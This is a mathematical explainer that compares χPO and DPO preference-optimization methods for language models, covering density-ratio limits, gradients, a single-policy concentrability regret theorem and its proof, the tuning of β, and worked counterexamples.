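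The exponential can cause numerical problems. A language model generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the response's density ratio $z$ is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 200 tokens becomes 10 percent more likely, $\log z$ is about 19, but $z$ is about 190 million. Huang and her co-authors used a modified link in their experiments, partly for this reason.

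In the earlier DPO example, training has moved both responses to a probability of 0.02, and their density ratios are 2 and 0.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, χPO's new link gives an implicit reward gap of $0.1\,(\phi(2) - \phi(0.5)) = 0.289$, about twice DPO's. The same policy therefore implies a 57.2 percent chance that a person prefers the first response, compared with 53.5 percent under DPO.

DPO and χPO differ much more at a 90 percent chance, which DPO can reach only by lowering the rejected response's probability almost to zero. χPO reaches it by raising the preferred response's probability to about 0.19 and leaving the rejected one's at 0.02.

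### How much KL is needed

The KL term's job is to keep probabilities above zero, and in theory a tiny amount of it will do. Huang and colleagues also analyze the penalty

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \phi_\gamma(z) = z + \gamma \log z,$$

with $\gamma$ greater than 0 and at most 1. However small $\gamma$ is, $\gamma \log z$ still falls to $-\infty$ at zero, so the reward formula still holds.

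Increasing $\gamma$ up to 1 also changes the guarantee for χPO only by a constant factor. The KL divergence is never more than twice the chi-squared divergence, so even with $\gamma = 1$ the mixed penalty on a policy is at most three times the chi-squared penalty alone.

The choice of $\gamma$ may matter more in practice. Suppose that $\beta = 0.05$, that the preferred response stays at a ratio of 1, and that training must create a reward gap of 1 only by lowering the rejected response's ratio. With $\gamma = 1$, that ratio has to fall to about 6 in a billion, close to the 2 in a billion that DPO requires. With $\gamma = 0.1$, it has to fall to about $10^{-83}$. A small $\gamma$ makes the implicit reward insensitive to reductions in probability, so fitting a low reward requires an extreme reduction. Huang and her co-authors acknowledge that $\gamma$ can affect two of the theorem's assumptions,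 the range of the implicit rewards and whether the model can represent the best policy, so the theorem may not capture all of its practical effects.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses the same mixture in a method that learns from numerical ratings as well as comparisons. The method also keeps the KL term, although the paper treats the chi-squared divergence as the larger of the two.

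### The best policy under the mixed penalty

To find the policy that χPO aims for, one has to invert the link, that is, to solve $z + \log z = s$ for $z$. Taking the exponential of both sides gives $z e^z = e^s$. The Lambert W function solves equations of this kind: $W(y)$ is the number $x$ for which $x e^x = y$. For example, $W(e) = 1$, because $1 \cdot e^1 = e$. So $z = W(e^s)$, and the best policy for a reward $r$ is

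$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; W\!\left(\exp\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\lambda(x)$ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to one. (Nobody has to compute $W$ during training, because the loss uses only $\phi$.)

Huang and colleagues show that $W(e^s)$ behaves like the KL solution when $s$ is at most 1 and like the chi-squared solution when $s$ is at least 1. In the first range, it lies between $e^{s-e}$ and $e^s$, so it shrinks exponentially as the reward falls. In the second, it lies between $s/2$ and $s$, so it grows roughly in proportion to the reward. At $s = -5$, the mixed and KL formulas both give a ratio of 0.0067. At $s = 5$, the mixed formula gives 3.7 and the KL formula gives 148.

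This limits how far the best policy can move. Density ratios average 1 under the reference model, so every policy has some response with a ratio of at most 1, where $\phi$ is at most $\phi(1) = 1$. If rewards span a range of $R_{\max}$, the values of $\phi$ for any two responses differ by at most $R_{\max}/\beta$. No response can therefore have $\phi(z)$ above $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$. For ratios above 1, $z$ is smaller than $\phi(z)$, which gives

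$$z \le 1 + \frac{R_{\max}}{\beta} \quad \text{for χPO}, \qquad z \le \exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta}\right) \quad \text{for DPO}.$$

χPO has the same limit as a pure chi-squared penalty, so the added KL term does not weaken it. The same argument shows that no ratio can fall below $\exp(-R_{\max}/\beta)$ under either method. Huang et al. prove that the χPO bounds are tight up to constant factors.

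For example, suppose $\beta = 0.05$, the true reward gap is 1, and the rejected response has a ratio of 1. Under DPO, the preferred response's ratio $z$ must satisfy $\log z = 20$, which gives about 485 million. Under χPO, it must satisfy $z + \log z = 21$, which gives about 18.

A long response can reach a ratio of 485 million through small changes to each token. Spread evenly over 200 tokens, that ratio makes each token 10.5 percent more likely, while χPO's ratio of 18 makes each token only 1.5 percent more likely. Because the bound applies to whole responses, χPO has very little room to change each token in a long response.

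Comparing the methods at equal $\beta$ somewhat favours χPO, because χPO behaves like DPO with twice the $\beta$ when $z$ is close to 1. There, $z - 1$ is close to $\log z$, so $\phi(z)$ is about $1 + 2\log z$. Doubling DPO's $\beta$ to 0.1 lowers the required ratio to about 22,000, still more than a thousand times χPO's.

These limits hold for the optimal policy when the reward is bounded. They may not hold for a model that is partway through training or has fitted the comparisons badly. The loss has no term for a response that appears in no comparison, so it doesn't directly stop training from raising that response's ratio above the limit.

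### What changes in the gradient

The gradient shows how the link affects each training step. The derivative of $\phi$ is $1 + 1/z$, and the gradient of $z$ is $z \nabla \log \pi$, because the reference model stays fixed. Multiplying the two gives

$$\nabla \phi(z) = (1 + z)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

Write $\Delta$ for the implicit reward gap $\beta\phi(z_w) - \beta\phi(z_l)$. As long as the gap is within the clipping limits, the gradient of the loss is

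$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\Delta)\Big[(1 + z_w)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - (1 + z_l)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\Big].$$

The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is the probability that the policy's implicit reward assigns to the wrong answer, so a pair that the policy already predicts well has little influence. DPO's gradient has the same form, with its own gap in $\Delta$ and both weights equal to 1. (For a general $\gamma$, the weight is $\gamma + z$.)

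The following table shows the effect at $\beta = 0.05$. It sets the implicit reward to zero at a ratio of 1, which doesn't change the loss because the loss depends only on differences between implicit rewards.

| Density ratio | Implicit reward, DPO | Implicit reward, χPO | Gradient weight, DPO | Gradient weight, χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.35 | −0.40 | 1 | 1.001 |
| 0.1 | −0.12 | −0.16 | 1 | 1.1 |
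| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 1 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 5.2 | 1 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 50 | 1 | 1,001 |

χPO discourages large ratios even though it gives them large gradients, because the weight is also the rate at which the implicit reward changes. Doubling a preferred response's ratio from 18 to 36 adds 0.93 to its implicit reward under χPO and 0.035 under DPO. The χPO policy therefore reaches the gap that the comparisons support after moving much less, and then $\sigma(-\Delta)$ shrinks.

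The weight matters more when a person rejects a response that training has made more likely. If that response has a ratio of 18, χPO pushes its log-probability down with a weight of 19. DPO pushes it down no harder than it would a response with a ratio near zero.

When the ratio $z$ is well below 1, χPO behaves almost like DPO. DPO's implicit reward is $\beta \log z$ and χPO's is $\beta(z + \log z)$, so they differ by $\beta z$, which is less than $\beta$, and χPO's weight approaches DPO's weight of 1. Lowering a response's ratio from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces its implicit reward by $2.30\beta$ under DPO and by $2.39\beta$ under χPO. So once a response has become much less likely than it was, χPO does little more than DPO to keep its probability from falling further.

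The DPO recipe depends on $f'$ falling to $-\infty$ at zero, but *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that this also creates a degenerate solution. Training can minimize any loss from this family by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever the reference model's probabilities are. The best-fitting gap would be finite if every pair appeared many times and people sometimes disagreed, but real datasets usually record one judgment per pair. χPO's clipping puts a floor under the rejected response's ratio, since the loss stops falling at a gap of $2R_{\max}$, but the floor is very low. With $R_{\max} = 1$, $\beta = 0.05$ and the preferred response at a ratio of 1, it is about $10^{-17}$.

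DPO often makes the preferred response less probable along with the rejected one, a related problem that Pipano and colleagues call probability displacement. They prove that losses of this kind are equally consistent with a penalty that covers only the responses in the comparisons. Under that weaker penalty, if a response outside the comparisons has at least as high a learned reward, the best policy's ratio for every response in the comparisons is at or below the point where $f$ is smallest. That point is 0.37 for the KL penalty and 0.57 for χPO's $f$.

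The comparison favours χPO only slightly, and it depends on how one writes $f$. Adding a multiple of $z - 1$ to $f$ moves its minimum without changing the full divergence or the loss. DPO's $f$ has its minimum at 1 when written as $z \log z - z + 1$.

Pipano and colleagues propose a loss with the link $(\log z)/z$, whose gradient weight is $(1 - \log z)/z$. At $z = 0.1$ the weight is 33, compared with 1.1 for χPO, so the loss strongly raises the probability of a preferred response that has become rare. When $z$ exceeds about 2.7, the weight is negative, and making a response more likely lowers its implicit reward.

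χPO can still reduce displacement indirectly. Probability that leaves the recorded responses has to go to others, and the best χPO policy can't give any of them more than $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$ times its original probability. Huang and colleagues describe a case in which DPO makes every response in the data less likely, because it moves so much probability to a rare response that the data don't contain. In the same case, χPO makes the most common recorded response more likely.

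## What does the guarantee for χPO say, and how is it proved?

The limits on χPO's density ratios hold for the best policy under a known reward. In practice, χPO has to infer the reward from a finite set of noisy comparisons, and Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the regret of the policy it learns. The regret is $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$, where $J(\pi)$ is the average true reward of a policy $\pi$, $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, and $\pi^*$ is any policy that one would like to match, called the comparator. The bound depends on how well the data cover the comparator, and it holds even if the data cover many other policies badly.

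### Covering one policy or all of them

The concentrability coefficient $C^\pi$, the average density ratio, is 10 for a policy that gives only the best tenth of the reference model's responses, in their original proportions. It is one million for a policy that always gives the same response, if the reference model gives that response with probability one in a million.

A method achieves single-policy concentrability if the number of comparisons it needs to match a comparator grows only with that comparator's coefficient. Under all-policy concentrability, the number grows with the largest coefficient of any policy the method could have learned. Suppose the comparator is the best-tenth policy, and the method could have learned the one-in-a-million policy. The number of comparisons needed is then proportional to 10 under a single-policy guarantee and to one million under an all-policy guarantee.

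If a method picks the policy with the highest estimated average reward, its regret is at most the error in its estimate for the comparator plus the error in its estimate for the chosen policy. The second error can be very large, since the method may have chosen that policy only because it overestimated the policy's reward. A guarantee for such a method therefore has to allow for the worst-covered policy it could choose.

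Pessimism avoids this. Subtract from each estimate $\hat J(\pi)$ a penalty $P(\pi)$ that is at least as large as the estimate's error, and pick the policy with the highest result. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\hat\pi) - P(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi^*) - P(\pi^*) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) - 2P(\pi^*).$$

The first and last inequalities hold because the penalty is at least as large as the error, and the middle one holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalized estimate. The regret is therefore at most twice the comparator's penalty, regardless of the chosen policy's penalty. Estimates for badly covered policies can be very inaccurate, as long as their penalties are at least as large as their errors.

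### Pessimism before χPO

This argument comes from offline reinforcement learning, which learns to make decisions from a fixed log of past actions and rewards. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) start with the simplest case, a choice among a fixed set of options. In their example, the best option always gives a reward of 0.5, and every other option gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Most entries in the log are for the best option. But if another option was tried only once and happened to give 1, it has the highest average in the log. They prove that for every log size of at least 500 entries, there is a problem on which picking the option with the highest average loses almost 0.3 in expected reward, even though the best option makes up more than 90 percent of the log.

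They fix this by subtracting $\sqrt{\log(2K/\delta)/(2N)}$ from each option's average, where $K$ is the number of options, $N$ is the number of times the option appears in the log, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. With 100 options and $\delta = 0.01$, the penalty is 2.2 for an option tried once and 0.022 for one tried 10,000 times. The lucky option's score falls from 1 to −1.2, and the best option's falls from 0.5 to 0.48.

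Up to a logarithmic factor, the regret of this rule is of the order of $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the size of the log and $1/C$ is the share of it that the best option makes up. If $C$ is at least 2, no method has a better worst case. (Rashidinejad and her co-authors define concentrability with the largest density ratio instead of the average, but the two are equal for a policy that always makes the same choice.)

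Counting does not work for language models, because nearly every long response appears in the data at most once. The penalty has to be computed from the models' probabilities. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, did this for sequences of decisions. Their penalty is an f-divergence between the distribution of situations and actions that a policy produces and the distribution in the data. They also showed that a version without the penalty can fail even with unlimited data. In their counterexample, one action leads to a situation that isn't in the data, where one of two further choices gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The situation is worth 1 if the right choice is known, so the method rates the action as highly as a safe alternative. It may then choose the action, even though the data doesn't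 show which of the two further choices is right.

χPO's penalty descends more directly from the one that Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins (2023), in *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism*, designed for contextual bandits, where each decision depends on a context, much as a response depends on a prompt. For each context it adds up $\pi(a \mid x)/\mu(a \mid x)$ over all possible actions $a$, where $\mu$ is the policy that produced the log. The attraction was computational. An ordinary supervised learning algorithm can optimize the penalized objective in a single run, whereas earlier general methods required an awkward optimization over the whole dataset.

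The sum is at least as large as the number of actions even when the policy equals $\mu$. That was tolerable in their experiments, which started from classification datasets with at most 26 classes, but a language model has vastly more possible responses. Huang and her co-authors use a smaller penalty, weighting each term by $\pi(a \mid x)$. This gives $\sum_a \pi^2/\mu$, the concentrability coefficient, which is 1 when the policy equals $\mu$, regardless of the number of responses.

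### The theorem

The theorem assumes $n$ comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, with both responses drawn independently from the reference model and a largest true reward $R_{\max}$ of at least 1. χPO searches a class of policies $\Pi$, such as all the settings of a network's weights, and returns the policy with the lowest loss. Under two assumptions described below, the following bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for all comparators at once:

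$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \underbrace{V_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}}_{\text{statistical error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\beta\, C^{\pi^*}}_{\text{bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{V_{\max}^2 e^{4R_{\max}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}_{\text{overoptimization error}}.$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. It appears inside a logarithm, so multiplying the number of policies by a thousand adds only about 7 to $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$. The theorem assumes a finite class, but standard arguments extend it to infinite ones. $V_{\max}$ bounds the size of the implicit reward gaps.

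The exponential factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model, under which people choose the better response 99.3 percent of the time when the rewards differ by 5 and 99.8 percent when they differ by 6. Telling a gap of 5 from a gap of 6 therefore takes a very large number of comparisons.

The bias is what the penalty costs by holding the policy back from the comparator, and it grows with $\beta$. The overoptimization error is what the policy can lose by exploiting errors in its own implicit reward, and it grows as $\beta$ shrinks. Both can be small if $n$ is large. With the best $\beta$ for a given comparator, all three terms have the same order, and the bound becomes

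$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The bound depends only on the comparator's coefficient, so this is single-policy concentrability. The comparator can be the reference model, whose coefficient is 1, so with enough data χPO can't leave the model much worse than it started.

### The assumptions

The first assumption, realizability, is that the class $\Pi$ contains the policy that is optimal for the true reward under the mixed penalty. Equivalently, some policy in $\Pi$ has an implicit reward equal to the true reward, up to a constant that may depend on the prompt. A large network may come close to satisfying this, but nobody can check whether it does, and the required policy changes with $\beta$.

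The second assumption is that for every policy in the class and every pair of responses to a prompt, the implicit rewards differ by at most $V_{\max}$. For the policy that realizability requires, the gaps are true reward gaps, which can't exceed $R_{\max}$. In principle a developer could therefore delete every policy with larger gaps from the class without losing the right one. Huang and colleagues propose $2R_{\max}$ as the cut-off. Deleting policies from a neural network's range is hard in practice, and this is why the loss clips reward gaps at $2R_{\max}$ instead. (A variant that trains a separate reward model avoids $V_{\max}$ altogether.)

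The theorem also applies to the exact minimizer of the loss over the policy class. A training run starts at the reference model, follows gradients, and may stop before reaching that minimizer. The theorem doesn't cover the policies along the way.

### The proof

For χPO, minimizing the loss is the same as fitting a reward model by maximum likelihood, with the implicit rewards of the policies in $\Pi$ as the candidates. Realizability puts the true reward among them. A standard result then limits how far the predicted preference probabilities can be from the true ones: the average squared Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is at most $2L/n$, where $L$ is short for $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$. An error in a reward gap is at most $8R_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}$ times the Hellinger distance. Squaring that factor gives a limit on the mean squared error of the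 clipped reward gaps, for pairs of responses from the reference model:

$$\varepsilon^2 \;\le\; \frac{128\,R_{\max}^2\,e^{4R_{\max}}\,L}{n}.$$

So the implicit reward $\hat r$ is accurate on the kind of data that χPO learned from, though not necessarily elsewhere.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which earlier tied the growth of reward errors to the chi-squared divergence, limits the damage. If one response comes from a policy $\pi$ and the other from the reference model, the average size of the error in their reward gap is at most

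$$k\sqrt{C^\pi}, \qquad k = \frac{2V_{\max}}{R_{\max}}\,\varepsilon.$$

The factor $2V_{\max}/R_{\max}$ comes from undoing the clipping, because the next step needs the unclipped implicit reward. Clipping affects only gaps above $2R_{\max}$, and no true gap exceeds $R_{\max}$, so every clipped pair has an error of at least $R_{\max}$. If the mean squared error is small, there can be few such pairs. This argument would fail with a clip at $R_{\max}$, because a clipped pair could then have an error arbitrarily close to zero.

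The next step connects the implicit reward to the penalty. Define the penalized score of any policy under $\hat r$ as

$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \beta\big[D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

The learned policy maximizes the score $S$ over all policies. The link function $\phi$ was built so that, at the maximum of $S$, the implicit reward $\hat r$ must equal $\beta\phi(z)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The learned policy meets this condition because $\hat r$ was defined as its $\beta\phi(z)$, and the condition is sufficient because $S$ is concave. χPO therefore optimizes a pessimistic objective although its loss contains no explicit penalty. Any policy with positive probabilities maximizes $S$ when $S$ uses that policy's own implicit reward, so the data matter only for making $\hat r$ accurate.

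Since $S(\hat\pi) \ge S(\pi^*)$, the regret splits into two parts:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \big[J(\pi^*) - S(\pi^*)\big] + \big[S(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The first bracket is how much the score underrates the comparator, and the second is how much it overrates the learned policy. Implicit rewards are only meaningful up to a constant, so the proof measures the true and implicit rewards relative to their averages under the reference model. Both brackets then contain errors in reward gaps, and $k\sqrt{C^\pi}$ bounds these errors.

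For the comparator, the penalty adds to the error. The KL divergence is at most twice the chi-squared divergence, and the chi-squared divergence is $(C^{\pi^*}-1)/2$, so the first bracket is at most

$$k\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}} + \tfrac32\beta\,(C^{\pi^*}-1).$$

(The printed proof leaves out the factor of 2 between the divergences. The inequality then fails, for example, for the policy that drops the worse half of the reference model's responses. Restoring the factor leaves the theorem's final constant valid for χPO.)

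For the learned policy, the penalty works against the error. Dropping the KL term, which can only help, leaves

$$k\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}} - \tfrac12\beta\,(C^{\hat\pi}-1) \;\le\; \frac{k^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\beta}{2}.$$

The left side has a maximum because a square root grows more slowly than a straight line, and the right side is that maximum. The bound therefore needs no assumption about the learned policy's coverage. Suppose $k = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$. If the learned policy's coefficient is 4, its score may be too high by 0.2 before the penalty and by 0.125 after it. If the coefficient is 100, the error could reach 1, but the penalty is about 2.5, so the penalized score can't be too high. A KL penalty with the same $\beta$ would subtract at most 0.23 in the second case, because the KL divergence is at most $\log C^{\hat\pi}$.

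Adding the two parts gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; k\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}} + \tfrac32\beta\,C^{\pi^*} + \frac{k^2}{2\beta},$$

and substituting the value of $k$ turns this into the theorem.

The limit on implicit rewards would give a guarantee even without pessimism, but Huang and colleagues note that this guarantee would be looser. If no two implicit rewards differ by more than $V_{\max}$, then no density ratio can exceed $1 + V_{\max}/\beta$, by the same argument that gave $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$ for the best policy. The data then cover every policy in the class to that extent, so an all-policy guarantee follows. Putting $V_{\max}/\beta$ in place of the learned policy's coefficient gives an error of about $k\sqrt{V_{\max}/\beta}$, and balancing that against the bias makes the regret fall as $n^{-1/3}$. Cutting the regret to a tenth would then take 1,000 times as many comparisons, rather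 than the 100 times needed under the theorem.

This limit is a benefit of the chi-squared term. A class that contains DPO's target policy may have to allow ratios as high as $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, so the equivalent assumption for DPO would guarantee very little coverage at small $\beta$.

### Choosing β

Setting $\beta = k/\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$ makes the bound $3k\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$, which is close to its minimum. Dividing this $\beta$ by ten roughly doubles the bound, while multiplying it by ten makes the bound more than five times as large.

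This choice requires the comparator's coefficient, but choosing the comparator is difficult. Policies with higher true reward usually have higher coefficients, and finding the comparator that best balances the two requires knowing the true reward.

Without that knowledge, one can set $\beta = k$. The guarantee then holds for all comparators at once, but the regret grows in proportion to $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root. For a comparator with a coefficient of 100, the bound is about five times higher than with the ideal $\beta$, and reducing it to the ideal level takes almost 30 times as much data.

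Huang and colleagues prove that a single value of $\beta$ can achieve the square root for all comparators if the policy class is derived from a fixed class of reward models. The policy class can then change with $\beta$, so that realizability holds at every value. For each $\beta$, the theorem gives a lower bound on the learned policy's true reward, equal to the maximum over all comparators of the comparator's true reward minus the regret bound. The $\beta$ with the highest lower bound guarantees at least as much reward as choosing the best $\beta$ for any one comparator. But computing these lower bounds requires every comparator's true reward, and the paper offers no way to find this $\beta$ from data.

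The formula for $k$ doesn't give a usable number either. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $V_{\max} = 2$, $k$ is about $334\sqrt{L/n}$, so the recommended $\beta$ falls to 0.05, a common setting for DPO, only once $n$ reaches about 45 million times $L/C^{\pi^*}$. Wang and colleagues had a similar theorem for contextual bandits and still tuned $\beta$. Tuning is harder here than in most of machine learning because held-out comparisons may not reveal overoptimization. Comparing values of $\beta$ properly requires new judgments of what each trained model writes, and these aren't available in the offline setting.

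### How much the bound says

The appendix to the paper gives the theorem with its constants, for any weight $\gamma$ on the KL term. With $\beta$ tuned to the comparator,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; (64 + 4\gamma)\,V_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that $R_{\max} = 1$, and we set $V_{\max} = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the factor in front of the square root is about 1,005. Regret can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until $n$ is about a million times $C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$. Guaranteeing regret below 0.5, which is still a weak result, takes about 4 million times that quantity. With only 100 policies in the class, a 5 percent chance of failure and $C^{\pi^*} = 10$, that is about 300 million comparisons.

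Language models form a far larger class. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion. Counting settings is a crude measure of a network's flexibility. A finer measure would give a smaller number, but it would have to be many orders of magnitude smaller before the requirement could be met in practice.

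Some of the excess comes from loose steps in the proof. The conversion from Hellinger distance to reward gaps uses a factor of $8R_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}$, which is 59 when $R_{\max} = 1$, but a direct calculation shows that 6.7 is enough. That change alone reduces 4 million to about 50,000. The exponential dependence on $R_{\max}$ is harder to remove, and Huang and colleagues describe it as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. For a target regret of $R_{\max}/2$, raising $R_{\max}$ from 1 to 2 multiplies the required data by about 55.

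The concentrability coefficient can be a worse problem than the constants. It averages the density ratio of whole responses, so a comparator that makes each of 200 tokens 10 percent more likely than the reference policy does has a coefficient of about 190 million. Even with the reduced constant, guaranteeing a regret below 0.5 would then take about $10^{13}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$ comparisons. Huang and colleagues show that the theorem still applies when each token is treated as a separate decision, but the coefficient still averages the density ratio of whole responses.

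Length alone doesn't make the coefficient large. The policy that gives the best tenth of the reference model's responses has a coefficient of 10 whether they are 20 tokens long or 2,000. A policy that draws 16 responses and keeps the truly best one has a coefficient of about 8, again regardless of length. The theorem is most informative about comparators like these, which select from what the reference model already writes. It is much less informative about a comparator with a consistently different style, because small changes in the odds at almost every token compound into a large coefficient over a long response.

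In the conference version of their paper, Huang and colleagues call χPO a "new theoretical algorithm", and the theorem is more useful for its rates than for the numerical values of its bound. With $\beta$ tuned, halving the regret takes four times as many comparisons, and matching a comparator with twice the coefficient takes twice as many. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the policy class, even if the added policies are badly covered, provided that their implicit rewards stay within $V_{\max}$. It doesn't depend on the number of possible responses. In the simplest case, a fixed set of options without prompts, Huang and colleagues believe that the bound is optimal in general. Their evidence is the result of Rashidinejad and colleagues that no method can beat $\sqrt{C/n}$ in the worst case, even when the data include the rewards themselves.

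## When is a KL penalty provably too weak, and when is it enough?

The theorem for χPO is an upper bound on regret, so it doesn't show that DPO does worse. Huang and colleagues use an example small enough to solve by hand to argue that it does.

### Four responses, two of them missing from the data

The example has one prompt and four possible responses. For a dataset of ten comparisons ($n = 10$), the numbers are:

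| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good but rare | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| Bad and rare | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| Filler | 40% | 0 | 0 |

The learner considers only the two reward functions in the last two columns. They differ only on the rare responses, so only a comparison that includes a rare response can distinguish them. Ten comparisons contain 20 responses, and there is a 12 percent chance ($0.9^{20}$) that none of them is rare. If none is, both reward functions fit the data equally well, and Huang and colleagues suppose that the learner picks the wrong one. For other values of $n$, each rare response has probability $1/(2n)$, so the chance of missing both stays above 6 percent however large the dataset is.

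No method can reliably find the good rare response from such data. But a method should be able to match a policy that always gives the safe response, since that policy's concentrability coefficient is only 2. This policy is the comparator, so regret is 0.5 minus the learned policy's true average reward.

DPO and χPO learn the same wrong reward but turn it into different policies. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO multiplies the bad response's probability by $e^{10}$ and the safe response's by $e^5$, which gives weights of about 1,101 and 74. After normalization, the bad response has 94 percent of the probability. Under χPO, the bad response's $z + \log z$ exceeds the safe response's by 5. The density ratios $z$ are then about 5.2 and 1.4, so the bad response has 26 percent of the probability.

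| | Reference model | DPO, β = 0.1 | χPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.56 | χPO, β = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 6% | 72% | 62% | 73% |
| Good but rare | 5% | 0.004% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Bad and rare | 5% | 94% | 26% | 15% | 20% |
| Filler | 40% | 0.03% | 1.6% | 20% | 6% |
| Regret | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.165 | 0.127 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO makes the model much worse than it was before training. Doubling DPO's $\beta$ to 0.2 makes the comparison fairer, but the regret is still 0.28.

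The last two columns use the $\beta$ that minimizes each method's regret, and most of the gap disappears. DPO now gives the bad response less often than χPO, but it keeps giving filler responses, because a penalty strong enough to limit the bad response also stops the policy from dropping responses that the data show to be worthless.

The example also depends on an unlucky guess. If the learner broke the tie with a coin flip, then in half of the cases DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ would give the good rare response 94 percent of the time. Its average regret would be almost zero, slightly below χPO's, because DPO's large gains and losses roughly cancel in this example.

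If there are ten rare responses instead of two, each with probability 1 percent, and only one is good, a learner with no idea which one it is will guess right one time in ten. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's average regret is then about 0.30 and χPO's is about 0.04, so DPO fails even without an adversary to break the tie.

### A stronger penalty and a second prompt

Huang and colleagues present the four-response example as one in which no choice of $\beta$ lets DPO compete. Their calculation for it covers only $\beta \le 1/(2\log n)$, where DPO's regret stays above a constant however large $n$ is. A larger $\beta$ rescues DPO. Write $t = e^{1/(2\beta)}$, the factor by which DPO multiplies the safe response's probability before normalizing. DPO's regret is then

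$$\frac{t^2 + n - 3}{2(t+1)(t+n-1)}.$$

For large $n$ this is smallest near $t = \sqrt n$, which means $\beta = 1/\log n$. The bad response's weight is then $n \times 1/(2n) = 1/2$, the filler's is about the same, and the safe response's is $\sqrt n/2$. The regret is close to $1/\sqrt n$, the same rate that the χPO theorem guarantees.

χPO itself does better than its guarantee here. The table gives each method's regret at its best $\beta$, still assuming the wrong guess:

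| $n$ | DPO: best β | DPO: regret | χPO: best β | χPO: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.165 | 0.14 | 0.127 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.082 | 0.07 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.0098 | 0.04 | 0.0003 |

χPO's regret falls roughly as $(\log n)/n$. It can use a smaller $\beta$, which nearly eliminates the filler, because the bad response's ratio grows only in proportion to $1/\beta$.

To show that no $\beta$ gives DPO a good rate, Huang and colleagues need a problem in which a large $\beta$ also does harm. Their Proposition A.1 adds a second prompt that is as common as the first. On the new prompt, the reference model gives the best response half the time. That response has a small reward $\zeta = \log 2/(2\log n)$, and every other response has zero reward. The learner is given all of this information, so the only risk on this prompt is that a large $\beta$ keeps the policy too close to the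 reference model.

If $\beta$ is at least $1/(2\log n)$, then $\zeta/\beta$ is at most $\log 2$. DPO can therefore raise the odds of the best response from 1 to 1 to at most 2 to 1, and the policy misses the reward $\zeta$ at least a third of the time. Averaged over both prompts, the regret is at least

$$\frac{\zeta}{6} = \frac{\log 2}{12 \log n} \approx \frac{0.058}{\log n}.$$

The paper's constant is slightly looser, with 16 in place of 12. If $\beta$ is smaller than $1/(2\log n)$, the original prompt causes a regret of at least $1/16$. So for any $\beta$, DPO's regret is at least of order $1/\log n$ with constant probability.

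A logarithm grows so slowly that halving this bound requires squaring the number of comparisons. Getting it below 0.001 takes more than $10^{25}$ comparisons. The χPO theorem guarantees a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ on the same problems.

The proposition is about worst cases, and the problem changes with $n$. As $n$ grows, the rare responses become rarer and $\zeta$ shrinks, so the proposition does not imply that DPO's regret falls as $1/\log n$ on any fixed problem. The regrets are also small. With 10,000 comparisons and the best $\beta$ for each method, I get about 0.013 for DPO and 0.0013 for χPO.

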